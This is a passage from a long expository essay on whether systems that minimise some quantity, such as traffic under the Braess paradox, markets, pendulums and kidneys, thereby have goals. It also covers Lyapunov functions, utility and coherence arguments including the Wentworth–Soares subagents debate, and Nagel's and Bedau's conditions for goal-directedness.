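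With *x* cars on the northern road and the rest on the southern, the function equals 97,500 + (*x* − 2,500)²/100. This is a parabola with its lowest point at 2,500 cars, and the traffic moves down it much as the marble rolls down the side of its bowl. The total travel time is also a parabola, 138,750 + (*x* − 2,250)²/50, but its lowest point is at 2,250 cars.

| Cars north | Cars south | Minutes north | Minutes south | Total travel time | Beckmann function |
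|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 40 | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| 2,250 | 1,750 | 32.5 | 37.5 | 138,750 | 98,125 |
| 2,400 | 1,600 | 34 | 36 | 139,200 | 97,600 |
| 2,500 | 1,500 | 35 | 35 | 140,000 | 97,500 |

As drivers recover from the false report, they pass the split that minimises their total travel time and keep switching. By the time they reach equilibrium, the total is back where it was just after the report. They overshoot because a driver who switches doesn't count the delay she causes others. With 2,400 cars on the northern route and 1,600 on the other, moving north saves her 1.99 minutes. It also saves the 1,599 drivers she leaves behind a hundredth of a minute each, about 16 minutes in all, but it delays the 2,400 drivers she joins by a combined 24 minutes. Total travel time rises by about 6 minutes, while the Beckmann function falls by 1.99.

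The function is certain to fall only if drivers switch one at a time. If all 2,000 drivers on the southern road moved north on the same morning, it would rise from 100,000 to 120,000. Traffic can overshoot, as a grain price does when it reacts too strongly, so it matters that only a few drivers switch each day.

### Potential games

The economist Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that this way of counting applies well beyond roads, whenever people choose among shared facilities and the burden of using each one depends only on how many people use it. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined the general class of *potential games*, in which a single quantity, the *potential function*, changes by exactly the amount a player gains by moving. Self-interested moves therefore drive the system to a minimum or maximum of this function.

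As a result, players who improve their positions one at a time must eventually stop. There are finitely many ways to assign 4,000 drivers to routes, and each improving switch lowers the function, so no assignment can occur twice. The switching ends only when no driver can improve by changing routes, which is an equilibrium.

In *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, Sandholm (2000) proved a similar result for populations so large that each person's effect is negligible. He assumed only that better choices tend to gain users and that people don't ignore a better choice indefinitely. Under these assumptions, behaviour converges to an equilibrium from any starting point. Such a system can therefore show both persistence and plasticity, though the proof assumes no purpose beyond each person's own gain.

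Sandholm also gives a condition for recognising such games. An extra driver on one route must delay drivers on a second route by as much as an extra driver on the second would delay drivers on the first. This holds if routes affect each other only through the roads they share. It fails where traffic on a main road holds up cars waiting in a side street but the waiting cars don't hold up the main road. As Boyce and colleagues explain, planners can't in general find the equilibrium of such a network by minimising a single function, so they use other mathematical methods.

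In one special case, the Beckmann function tracks a quantity people do care about, total travel time. Suppose the northern road takes 1 minute for every 100 cars on it and the southern road takes 3 minutes, with no fixed time on either. The 4,000 drivers settle at 3,000 on the northern road and 1,000 on the southern, and every trip takes 30 minutes. Total travel time is 120,000 minutes and the Beckmann function is 60,000. The function is half the total for every possible split, so drivers who lower one also lower the other. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, show that on any network where each road's travel time is proportional to its traffic, the equilibrium also minimises total travel time.

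Each driver in such a network follows the same rule as on the original two roads, where total travel time ends above its minimum. Here, total travel time falls to its minimum and returns there after every disturbance, so an observer might well conclude that the drivers were working together to keep it low. Adding a road can leave total travel time much further above its minimum than it was on the original two roads.

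### The Braess network

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described such a case in 1968. His paper, translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, gives an example in which extending the road network makes individual journeys longer. Easley and Kleinberg (2012) give a version with rounder numbers in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*.

Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes to the city. One crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a motorway. The other follows a different motorway and then crosses a second bridge. Each motorway always takes 45 minutes, and each bridge takes 1 minute for every 100 cars that use it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 minutes on a bridge and 45 on a motorway, or 65 in all. Together the drivers spend 260,000 minutes travelling, and no other split would lower that total.

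Now the city builds a short link from the far end of the first bridge to the near end of the second, so drivers can cross both bridges and avoid both motorways. The link takes no time to drive. The first driver to try it gets to work in about 40 minutes. Others follow, and the bridges fill up. But even with all 4,000 cars on it, a bridge takes only 40 minutes, still quicker than a motorway. Every driver therefore does better by using the link, whatever the others do. In the end they all use it and spend 80 minutes on the road, 15 more than before the city built it. Anyone who went back to one of the old routes would take 85.

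The table follows the drivers as they move to the link, with the rest always split evenly between the two old routes.

| Drivers using the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by an old route | Total travel time | Beckmann function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 260,000 | 220,000 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 258,750 | 208,125 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 260,000 | 197,500 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 270,000 | 180,000 |
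| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 320,000 | 160,000 |

A planner who wanted the lowest total travel time would let only 500 drivers use the link. This would save very little time compared with having no link, and the other 3,500 drivers would spend 67.5 minutes on the road while a 45-minute route was available. If traffic on the link stayed at 500, that would be some reason to suspect that the drivers were acting together, although the city could produce the same split with a toll.

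Before the link opened, the drivers settled on the best possible split and returned to it after disturbances. They would have done this whether they were collectively pursuing short journeys or each looking for a quicker route. Only their response to the link distinguishes these explanations, because drivers pursuing short journeys as a group could have ignored it and kept their 65 minutes.

Traffic shows the usual signs of a goal just as strongly after the change. Suppose a false report that the link has closed sends 1,000 drivers back to the old routes. The remaining 3,000 take 70 minutes, while those who left still take 80, so the report has helped 3,000 people and harmed nobody. But the 1,000 drivers notice that they could save 10 minutes by returning to the link, and over the following days they do, until everyone is back at 80. The traffic has returned to its earlier pattern after a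 disturbance, as if pursuing a goal, even though every driver would vote against that outcome.

Treating a low Beckmann function as the traffic's goal predicts nothing beyond what the drivers' own wish for a quick trip already predicts, because the function falls by exactly what each driver saves. No traffic count would contradict such a goal, since every equilibrium in this model minimises the function, and the link would count as a great success by that measure. But nobody has a reason to want the function low. At its minimum of 160,000, it comes to 40 minutes per driver, while every driver actually spends 80.

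Beckmann and colleagues remarked that equilibria in mechanics also solve minimisation problems, which had sometimes led to "speculation about nature's grand design". Quantities that a system minimises or maximises are easy to find. Nonetheless, a 1959 reviewer of their book, quoted by Boyce and colleagues, compared a highway system to a servomechanism, a device that corrects its own errors, like the steering of a homing torpedo. The comparison is fair with regard to feedback, because drivers do respond to delays. But a torpedo's steering corrects departures from a course towards the ship, whereas the Braess network has no target for total travel time. When a false report shortens journeys, the drivers' corrections lengthen them again.

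On the web page *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess writes that his result isn't a real paradox. It seems like one only if we forget that an equilibrium and an optimum are different.

The same effect occurs in a device made of springs and strings, which Roughgarden and Tardos describe. A spring hangs from a support, a short string joins it to a second spring, and the second spring carries a weight. Two longer strings hang slack, one from the support to the top of the second spring and the other from the bottom of the first spring to the weight. If someone cuts the short string, the longer strings pull tight and the weight rises, because each spring now carries half the weight instead of all of it. The uncut device held the weight lower without having any goal of doing so. In the mathematics, force corresponds to traffic and length to travel time, so cutting the short string is like closing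 the link.

### How much time equilibrium can waste

If travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, as in all the examples so far, the Beckmann function is never more than total travel time and never less than half of it. So when drivers' choices minimise the function, total travel time is at most twice the lowest possible.

Roughgarden and Tardos improved this limit from twice to four thirds. Their proof compares the equilibrium with the best routing in two stages.

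1. Send only half of the drivers, divided among the roads in the same proportions as at the equilibrium. This turns out to be the best way to route half the traffic. It costs at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, because half as many drivers each spend at least half as long on the road.
2. Add the other half of the drivers. Each one adds a trip and also slows everyone else down. Together these cost at least as much as one trip at the equilibrium, so the second half of the drivers add at least half of the equilibrium total.

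Total travel time at equilibrium is therefore at most four thirds of the lowest possible total. On the Braess network with 4,000 drivers, it is 24 per cent above the lowest total. The ratio reaches four thirds on a simpler network, where one road always takes 40 minutes and another takes 1 minute for every 100 cars on it. All 4,000 drivers end up on the second road and take 40 minutes each, for a total of 160,000 minutes. If half of them used the first road, the others would take only 20 minutes each and the total would be 120,000.

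This limit helps explain why traffic can look as if it aims for short journeys. On any network with such travel times, the total is at most a third above the best possible figure, and often much closer. On the two suburban roads the gap is under 1 per cent. A near-optimal result is no better evidence of a collective purpose here than it was in the market of random traders.

No such limit holds if travel times can rise very steeply. Suppose the second road has almost no delay until it nearly reaches capacity, and then takes 40 minutes once all 4,000 cars are on it. At equilibrium everyone still uses it. But a planner could divert a few cars to the first road and cut nearly everyone else's travel time to almost zero. For networks like this, Roughgarden and Tardos prove instead that total travel time at equilibrium is never more than the lowest possible total for twice as many drivers.

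### Evidence from real roads

The Braess effect depends on how many people drive. On the network with two bridges, the link shortens journeys when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers, because the bridges stay fairly clear. Between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers, it lengthens them. Above 9,000, the bridges are so slow that nobody uses the link, so it has no effect. These limits illustrate two general findings. Moreira and Zverovich (2026), in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, cite earlier work showing that on a network like Braess's the effect occurs only at intermediate levels of traffic. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) cites a proof that on any network where the effect occurs, nobody uses the new road once traffic is heavy enough.

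The oldest reported case comes from Stuttgart in the late 1960s. The city invested heavily in roads in its centre, but traffic did not improve as expected until the city closed a cross-street. Moreira and Zverovich call this report, which John Murchland discussed in 1970, "consistent with" the paradox. That wording seems suitably cautious, because a single closure can't show what traffic would have done if the street had stayed open.

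New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and congestion in the area reportedly fell. This is weaker evidence because the closure lasted only one day, a Sunday. In 2009 the city closed parts of Broadway at Times Square and Herald Square, traffic flow improved, and the closures became permanent. The longer trial is better evidence that traffic improved, but not that rerouting was the cause. Broadway cuts diagonally across the street grid, so closing it also simplifies the junctions, which could speed up traffic even if no driver changed route.

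Traffic around Seoul sped up after the government removed the Cheonggye Expressway to restore a stream. Such a large project gives people time to change more than their route, and they may take a bus, travel at another hour or stop making the trip. French planners who studied the removal of main roads found that some car trips disappeared. The number of drivers in the Braess network stays at 4,000, so a closure that speeds up traffic by reducing the number of trips is not an example of the effect. Neither is a new road that fills up because it attracts people who didn't drive before.

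To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record routes and the number of trips before and after a closure, and preferably reopen the road to see whether the delay came back. Models avoid the problem by holding the number of drivers fixed. Youn, Gastner and Jeong used one in 2008 to identify streets in Boston, New York and London whose closure should shorten journeys, a result Sadler uses for teaching in *Environmental Networks*. They based this prediction on assumed travel times and did not close any streets to check it. In *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic*, Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2022) simulated individual vehicles on a small grid with stop signs at every junction. Adding a path did not increase the number of vehicles getting through, and reduced it when the path was more attractive. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on the original model's simple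 formulas, though the vehicles were still simulated.

Physical experiments give firmer evidence for the mathematics, but not for how drivers behave. Moreira and Zverovich mention one from 2022 that reproduced the effect in a laboratory-scale power grid, but drivers, unlike electric current, have habits and misjudge journeys. Braess, in slides also titled *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, asks whether the result fits the psychology of real drivers. Some inattention would weaken the effect without removing it. If drivers on the two-bridge network ignored any saving of less than 10 minutes, they would stop switching once 3,000 of them used the link. The average trip would then take 72.5 minutes, which is better than 80 but still worse than the 65 they had before.

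The effect is probably more common in some kinds of network than in others. Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that large random networks very probably contain roads whose removal would speed up traffic at some level of demand. Moreira and Zverovich studied networks with a hierarchy, like that of motorways, main roads and local streets. They assigned each road in Braess's network to a class, with lower classes slower, and estimated that the effect was generally very unlikely. In one case with ten classes, each with an empty-road travel time 10 per cent longer than the class above, at most 1.1 per cent of the possible assignments could produce the effect at any level of traffic.

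Their estimates depend on how they chose the classes and travel times and cover only a five-road network, so we can't infer from them how often a real city would benefit from closing a street. The equilibrium can also differ from the best routing without the Braess effect. Closing either of the two suburban roads would lengthen every trip, yet drivers still settle at 2,500 and 1,500 instead of the planner's 2,250 and 1,750.

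## Why a maximised quantity can almost always be found

Nearly every system maximises something, whether it's a market, a pendulum or a falling stone. People often take that quantity to be the system's goal, but it needn't be. Traffic, for example, behaves as if it were minimising the Beckmann function (which is the same as maximising its negative), although nobody wants that function to be low.

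### Quantities that only fall

For the grain market, take half the squared distance from the equilibrium price of 20 coins:

*V* = (*p* − 20)²/2

At a price of 25, *V* is 12.5. One market day later, the price is 22.50 and *V* is about 3.1. The day after that, *V* is about 0.8. If the price adjusts continuously, *V* changes at a rate of −5*k*(*p* − 20)², where *k* is the speed of adjustment. This rate is negative at every price except 20, so *V* keeps falling until the price settles.

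A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that never rises while a system runs undisturbed. If the quantity falls everywhere except at an equilibrium, where it is lowest, the system returns to that equilibrium after any small enough push. Engineers use these functions to prove that a system is stable without first working out its path.

Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, surveys the reverse question of whether every stable system has a Lyapunov function. By the end of the 1950s, mathematicians had largely settled this for equilibria of ordinary differential equations, and for the usual kinds of stability the answer is yes. A formula for the function can be very hard to find, but a simple construction shows why one exists, at least for systems that settle quickly. It adds up the system's squared distance from equilibrium over all future time, starting from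 the current state. As the system runs, some of that future becomes past, so the remaining sum shrinks. For the grain market this sum is (*p* − 20)²/(10*k*), which is *V* times a constant.

The recipe uses only the system's motion, so saying that the market is trying to minimise *V* adds nothing to saying that the price settles at 20. Other functions also fall as the price approaches 20, such as the fourth power of the distance, or a lopsided version that counts each coin above 20 twice. All these functions are lowest at 20 only because 20 is the equilibrium.

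In 1978 the mathematician Charles Conley extended the result to systems that may never settle. Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman (2026) explain his theorem in *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions*. The theorem covers any system that changes continuously and whose possible states form a closed and bounded set. Every such system has a Lyapunov function that falls along every path, except among states that the system can revisit, where it stays level. A state counts as one the system can revisit if a series of nudges could bring the system back to it, however small we require each nudge to be.

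Conley's proof builds the function from the system's attractors. For each attractor, the construction goes roughly as follows.

1. Give every state a score between 0 and 1. The attractor scores 0, states from which the system never approaches it score 1, and the rest get a score that depends on their distances from both.
2. Replace each score with the highest score the system will reach from then on. This number can't rise as the system runs, because the system only leaves possible high points behind.
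3. Average these numbers over the future, giving the near future more weight. The average falls for as long as the system is on its way to the attractor.

The function in the theorem is a weighted sum of the functions for all the attractors. For the pendulum of a wound clock, it falls while the pendulum recovers from a knock and stays constant once the regular swing has returned. Scarf's economy, in which prices cycle forever, also has such a function, but it never falls. Bernardi and colleagues apply the theory to models of an epidemic and of predators and their prey. Some quantity falls throughout as an epidemic dies down, but nobody would conclude from this that the disease had the goal of ending.

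### The falling stone

Physicists can also find a quantity that a whole path minimises. For a falling stone, this quantity is the *action*, which is the stone's kinetic energy minus its potential energy at each moment, added up over the whole fall. When a one-kilogram stone falls 20 metres in 2 seconds, taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the action is about −133 joule-seconds. Any other way of making the same drop in 2 seconds would give a higher action. At a steady speed, for example, it would be −100.

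Newton's laws give the stone's path of least action from the force on it at each moment, without using where it will land, so we don't need to say that the stone chooses that path. The action also isn't always at a minimum. If we follow a pendulum for more than half of a full swing, the action of its path is neither as low nor as high as possible. Tiny changes to the path just barely affect the action, and it is hard to see how that could be anyone's goal.

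*Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) recounts how Nagel used such *extremal principles* to answer the claim that biology differs from physics because only living things need explanations in terms of ends. Nagel replied that these principles let us state classical mechanics in terms of ends too. He also noted that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Nagel was defending a modest view of biology, but his argument applies equally to markets. If we can describe a stone this way, we learn nothing about a market from being able to describe it this way too.

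### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

For people and other choosers, the quantity maximised is usually utility. A *utility function* assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. If every outcome is assigned zero, a driver maximises her utility whatever she does, because no other choice would have scored higher.

This function predicts nothing, but it is just as easy to write one that only her actual behaviour maximises. Suppose she tosses a coin each morning to choose a road, and over four days she drives north, south, south and north. A function that assigns one to that history and zero to every other makes her a perfect maximiser, even though her choices were random. The function is no shorter than the record it is meant to explain, and it doesn't predict which road she will take on the fifth day. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness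 in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when applied to whole histories, so formal measures of goal-directedness have to exclude functions like this one.

The same point came up in a debate about *coherence arguments*, which some writers have used to predict that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Suppose a miller prefers rye to barley, barley to wheat and wheat to rye, and will pay a coin each time to swap his grain for one he prefers. After three swaps he has the grain he started with and three fewer coins. According to the argument, an agent that avoids such losses must act as if it maximised a utility function, and will therefore be goal-directed.

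The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the two. Grace (2021) defends a weaker claim than the original in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes an earlier step. The cited theorems give conditions under which a utility function can represent someone's preferences, but none shows that an agent who fails those conditions is liable to choose a strategy that leaves it worse off.

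Shah's objection is the one that matters for the inference from *F* to a goal, and I think it is plainly right. Even if some pressure pushes agents towards coherence, we can't tell from coherence alone what they are after. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the similar point that drawing strong conclusions from utility maximisation usually requires further assumptions, such as limits on which utility functions to allow. For example, the miller's three swaps look wasteful only because we assume that he cares about his grain and his coins, but if he enjoys swapping, all three were good trades.

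### The market as a single planner

Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that a competitive market equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, which is how much a little more income would add to their utility. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that the people with the least need therefore get the greatest weight.

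Suppose that Alice and Bob make up an entire economy. Alice owns 12 sacks of grain and 6 cheeses, and Bob owns 6 cheeses. Each has the utility ln *g* + ln *c*, where *g* is sacks of grain and *c* is cheeses. In equilibrium, one sack trades for one cheese. If each costs one coin, Alice's goods are worth 18 coins and Bob's are worth 6, so Alice ends up with 9 of each good and Bob with 3 of each. An extra coin would then add a third as much to Alice's utility as to Bob's, so a planner who maximised the sum of their utilities, counting Alice's three times, would choose the same division.

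Now suppose a court awards Alice's 6 cheeses to Bob. The total amounts of grain and cheese stay the same, and so do the prices, but Alice and Bob each end up with 6 of each good, and their weights become equal. The planner would have gone on giving Alice 9 and Bob 3, because the ruling didn't change what he cared about. Negishi's weights depend on who owns what, so they change to fit each new result.

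*The Economy's Potential* (2022) offers a quantity that avoids this difficulty. It is a weighted sum, across consumers, of the utility each gets from their goods minus the most they could get at the going prices. Whatever the weights, the sum is never positive and reaches zero only at the equilibrium. But at an equilibrium everyone has the best bundle they can afford, so each person's term is zero and the weights make no difference. Like *V*, this quantity is at its best at the equilibrium by definition.

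### The representative consumer

Many models of national economies go further and treat a whole population as one consumer who maximises a single utility function. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this is unjustified even if all the real people are maximisers, and that it leads to conclusions that are "usually misleading and often wrong".

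It does work for Alice and Bob. Each spends half of any extra coin on grain and half on cheese, so moving wealth between them doesn't affect their total demand for grain and cheese. The economist W. M. Gorman showed that, in general, total demand depends only on prices and total income exactly when an extra coin would lead everyone, rich or poor, to buy the same additional goods. Real populations don't meet this condition, since a hungry family spends an extra coin on bread and a brewer spends it on barley.

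In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find equally narrow conditions for the existence of a representative agent who inherits the structure of the population's preferences. Among other things, each person's utility must be linear in what they receive, so that the tenth cheese is worth as much as the first.

In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little individual maximising implies about a market. Even if everyone has a sensible utility function, total excess demand can respond to prices in almost any continuous way. The main restrictions are that doubling all prices must change nothing, and that the goods people want to buy must be worth as much in total as the goods they want to sell. In Scarf's example, the auctioneer's prices would have settled if one ordinary consumer had owned all three goods, but with three sensible households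 they cycled.

An economy always has a Lyapunov function but hardly ever has a representative consumer, because we have more freedom in choosing the Lyapunov function. Conley's theorem supplies one if we can pick any function of the economy's state. For a representative consumer, the market has to maximise one consumer's satisfaction with the total supply of goods. The claim that it does so has some content, and it is false for most markets.

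Even when a representative consumer predicts demand correctly, her preferences may be a poor guide to what anyone wants. According to *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, she can prefer situation B to situation A when every real consumer prefers A. The known examples were not robust, so it was unclear how serious the problem was. Similarly, opening the link in the Braess network lowers the Beckmann function but lengthens every driver's trip.

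### The debate over subagents

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019) concluded that financial markets generally have no utility function. By the coherence arguments, a good market should have one, because its prices leave few opportunities for easy profit. But a market's response to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which can't be inferred from prices alone.

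Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, illustrates this with two traders, though an arithmetic slip swaps their holdings. For a simpler example, suppose that in the grain and cheese economy Alice now cares twice as much about grain as about cheese, with utility 2 ln *g* + ln *c*, and Bob has the opposite taste. An outsider offers the market 2 sacks of grain for 2 cheeses. If Alice owns nearly all of the 12 sacks and 12 cheeses, the market accepts, because she would rather have 14 sacks and 10 cheeses. If Bob owns nearly everything, the market refuses. No utility function over the market's total goods fits both cases, because it would have to rank 14 sacks and 10 cheeses both above and below 12 of each.

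Wentworth proposed modelling such a market as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. The committee never trades in circles, so nobody can drain it of money. But it may refuse to move in either direction between two options, and no utility function represents that.

Soares, who took the other side in the dialogue, replied that Wentworth was looking at the wrong outcomes, because a market might have preferences about who gets which goods, not just about the totals. Wentworth answered with two trades. The first takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob 2 mushrooms. The second gives Alice 3 peppers and takes 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. Yet if they accepted both, Alice would be 2 peppers ahead and Bob no worse off, so she could give him a pepper and both would gain. Soares thought capable traders would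 do exactly that. Wentworth pointed out that they would need to make side deals at prices other than the market's.

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author argue that a committee whose members hold vetoes has a reason to turn itself into a single maximiser. Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it.

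| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They can fix this with a contract, made before any offers arrive, in which each gives up one veto. The contract might leave them with anchovy more often, which would be bad for John, or less often, which would be bad for David. They therefore choose at random which vetoes lapse, with the odds set to give them anchovy exactly as often as before. The only net effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni where they would have had mushroom. If both vetoes lapse, the pair has a complete ranking of toppings, which a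 utility function can represent.

The post presents this as a sketch and lists several gaps. For instance, John and David have to expect the same offers, and they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The post also challenges economists who deny that real markets have a representative agent, arguing that if the contracts are missing, somebody could make money by arranging them.

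Part of the answer is probably that such contracts are hard to write and enforce. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, modelled an economy in which people can't insure themselves against every misfortune, because capital markets are incomplete, and can't freely adjust their working time. The economy's total employment, consumption and wages could be explained as the choices of one household only if that household's utility function was unstable or had an implausible shape. US data often give the same result.

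Contracts could also keep Negishi's weights constant. Before the court ruled on the 6 cheeses, Alice and Bob could have agreed on how to divide the goods whichever way the ruling went. The weights would then have stayed the same, and the weighted sum would have predicted the division. So both of Wentworth's positions seem partly right to me. Traders may come to act like one maximiser if they can sign the necessary contracts, but generally won't otherwise. In either case, an investigator would learn more from looking for a contract than from fitting a utility function to the trades.

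### When a maximised quantity is informative

The claim that a system maximises a quantity is informative if it could have turned out to be false. For that, the quantity has to be specified before we see the behaviour, be much simpler than the behaviour it predicts, and stay the same when circumstances change. A thermostat's setting meets all three conditions, because someone chooses it beforehand, it is a single number that accounts for months of switching the furnace on and off, and it doesn't change with the weather.

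The grain market's *V* is simple, since a single number, 20, accounts for the price's return from any starting point. It is less clearly specified in advance. We can read the 20 off past prices or calculate it from supply and demand, but if we calculate it, the prediction comes from supply and demand rather than from *V*. *V* also fails as soon as circumstances change. When the new mill opens, the price climbs from 20 to 30 and *V* rises from 0 to 50. We could switch to (*p* − 30)²/2, but if we can choose a new function after every change, we can fit anything.

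Total travel time on the two suburban roads is a simple quantity that anyone can name in advance, so the claim that traffic minimises it can be tested. The claim is false, because the drivers don't settle at the split that gives the lowest total.

The Beckmann function passes the test, because we can calculate it from the roads' travel times before anyone sets out, and one rule covers a city with thousands of roads. The same rule holds after a parameter change, such as the new speed limit or the opening of the Braess link. So we do learn something real from it, but only about the drivers, whose own wish for a quick trip already explains all these predictions.

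## Conditions on inner structure and on value

A kidney can't be distinguished from a marble in a bowl by its steady behaviour or by a quantity it minimises, so the difference may lie in how each is built. The marble and bowl have hardly any working parts, while the kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in blood form an elaborate mechanism. Ernest Nagel tried to turn this contrast into a precise condition. Others have since proposed different structures, and Bedau thought it was a mistake to look for a structural condition at all.

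### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be *independent*. Within certain limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls the requirement somewhat obscure, but it is clearly meant to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Gravity and the bowl's slope determine the force pushing the marble back at each height, so height and force can't vary independently.

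The philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised this condition, and it has an obvious problem. In a healthy mammal, the amount of excess water in the blood determines how fast the kidneys remove it. The kidneys therefore seem to fail the condition for the same reason as the marble.

Nagel replied with the example of the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins two weighted arms, which swing outwards as it speeds up and partly close the steam valve. While the governor is connected, the spread of the arms depends on the engine's speed. When it is disconnected, any speed is compatible with any spread, so the dependence comes from how the machine is put together and not from the laws of nature alone. Nagel amended his condition to say that the variables must be independent apart from any dependence that the system itself creates.

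### Six versions of the condition

Nagel never made clear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tests several possibilities and a related proposal by the philosopher Robert Van Gulick.

Having two independent variables of some kind is not enough to make a system goal-directed. An ideal pendulum doesn't have two, but Bedau describes two modified pendulums that do. In one, the bob hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. The other pendulum hangs from a balloon, so the pull of gravity on it changes slightly with altitude. Neither has a goal. The objection doesn't depend on such unusual designs, since air resistance and other variables affect nearly every real pendulum.

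However, temperature and altitude don't help bring the bob back, whereas the kidneys and muscles both help restore the blood's water content. So we might require two independent *restoring* forces. Bedau's counterexample, which also seems decisive, is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the lowest point, but adding the magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal.

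Bedau next considers requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism don't work together, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the water in the blood and not to each other. Counting responses to the same thing as coordination would include the kidneys and muscles, but it would also include the pendulum, since gravity and magnetism both respond to the bob's position. The condition therefore fails as a general test for goals. Coordination might still matter for groups, where we want to know whether the members have a goal together, and a test for that doesn't have to include the kidneys and muscles.

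Another possible condition is that the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones. This is the version that the kidneys fail. Bedau argues that in a pendulum the two kinds of force balance at every moment. That can't be quite right, because a bob with balanced forces on it would not speed up on its way back. But his argument only requires that the displacement determine the restoring force, which it does.

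Bedau replies that the marble satisfies Nagel's amended condition as well as the steam engine does. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer returns, so its return depends on both the bowl's structure and gravity.

This refutation is weaker than it looks. A disconnected governor can still spread its arms, and the engine can still run at different speeds. A marble on a flat table, however, has no restoring force left to vary. Nagel could exclude the marble by requiring that both variables can still vary once the connection between them is broken, but this requirement would let in the grain market. If farmers never learned how much of their grain stayed unsold, they could still change their prices, but a surplus would no longer lead them to cut prices.

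McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, objects to Nagel on different grounds, arguing that there is no principled way to tell lawlike processes from others. The governor obeys natural laws, and so did the factory that made it. That is true, but Nagel needs only to distinguish what the laws determine for any arrangement of matter from what they determine for the governor's.

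Van Gulick suggested that a system has a goal only if the causal connection between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct. Bedau responds by imagining an absurd pendulum. It combines the balloon, the rubber band and the steel bob, hangs from a second pendulum, and swings above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody would say that all this equipment gives the pendulum a goal.

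The example shows that complexity isn't enough. But most of the additions complicate the bob's surroundings, while the magnet still pulls directly on the bob as soon as it strays. A defender could require the correction itself to involve several steps. The market would easily meet that requirement, because sacks have to go unsold, and farmers have to notice and decide to ask for less.

The table shows how an ideal marble, the kidneys and muscles, and the grain market fare under each version, using Bedau's reading of the amended condition.

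| Condition | Marble | Kidneys and muscles | Grain market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent variables | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Two independent restoring forces | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Restoring forces that are also coordinated | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Disturbance independent of correction | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Independent apart from what the system creates | Passes | Passes | Passes |
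| Indirect connection from disturbance to correction | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The market meets the condition just as well as the kidneys do. Farmers and millers supply its two restoring forces, and like the kidneys and muscles, they respond independently to a shared quantity. So even a revised condition that excluded every pendulum would not explain why the kidneys have a goal and the market doesn't. The failure of six conditions doesn't prove that a seventh must fail, and Bedau refers to a separate argument for that stronger claim.

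### Systems that need a constant inflow

A marble needs no energy to stay at the bottom of a bowl, but an animal that stops eating dies. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, uses this difference to define a goal as an attractor far from *thermodynamic equilibrium*, the state in which no energy flows and nothing further happens. He argues that persistence, plasticity and the other classic signs of goal-directedness all follow from having such an attractor. He also thinks that networks of chemical reactions tend to form self-maintaining organisations of this kind, which could explain how the first goal-directed systems arose.

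But a candle flame also needs a constant inflow, of wax and air, and it recovers its shape after a gentle puff. Hurricanes draw their energy from the heat of warm oceans. The philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich ground purpose in self-maintenance. According to McShea, they concede that it might be reasonable to call some of these systems purposive, though in a different and much simpler way than organisms.

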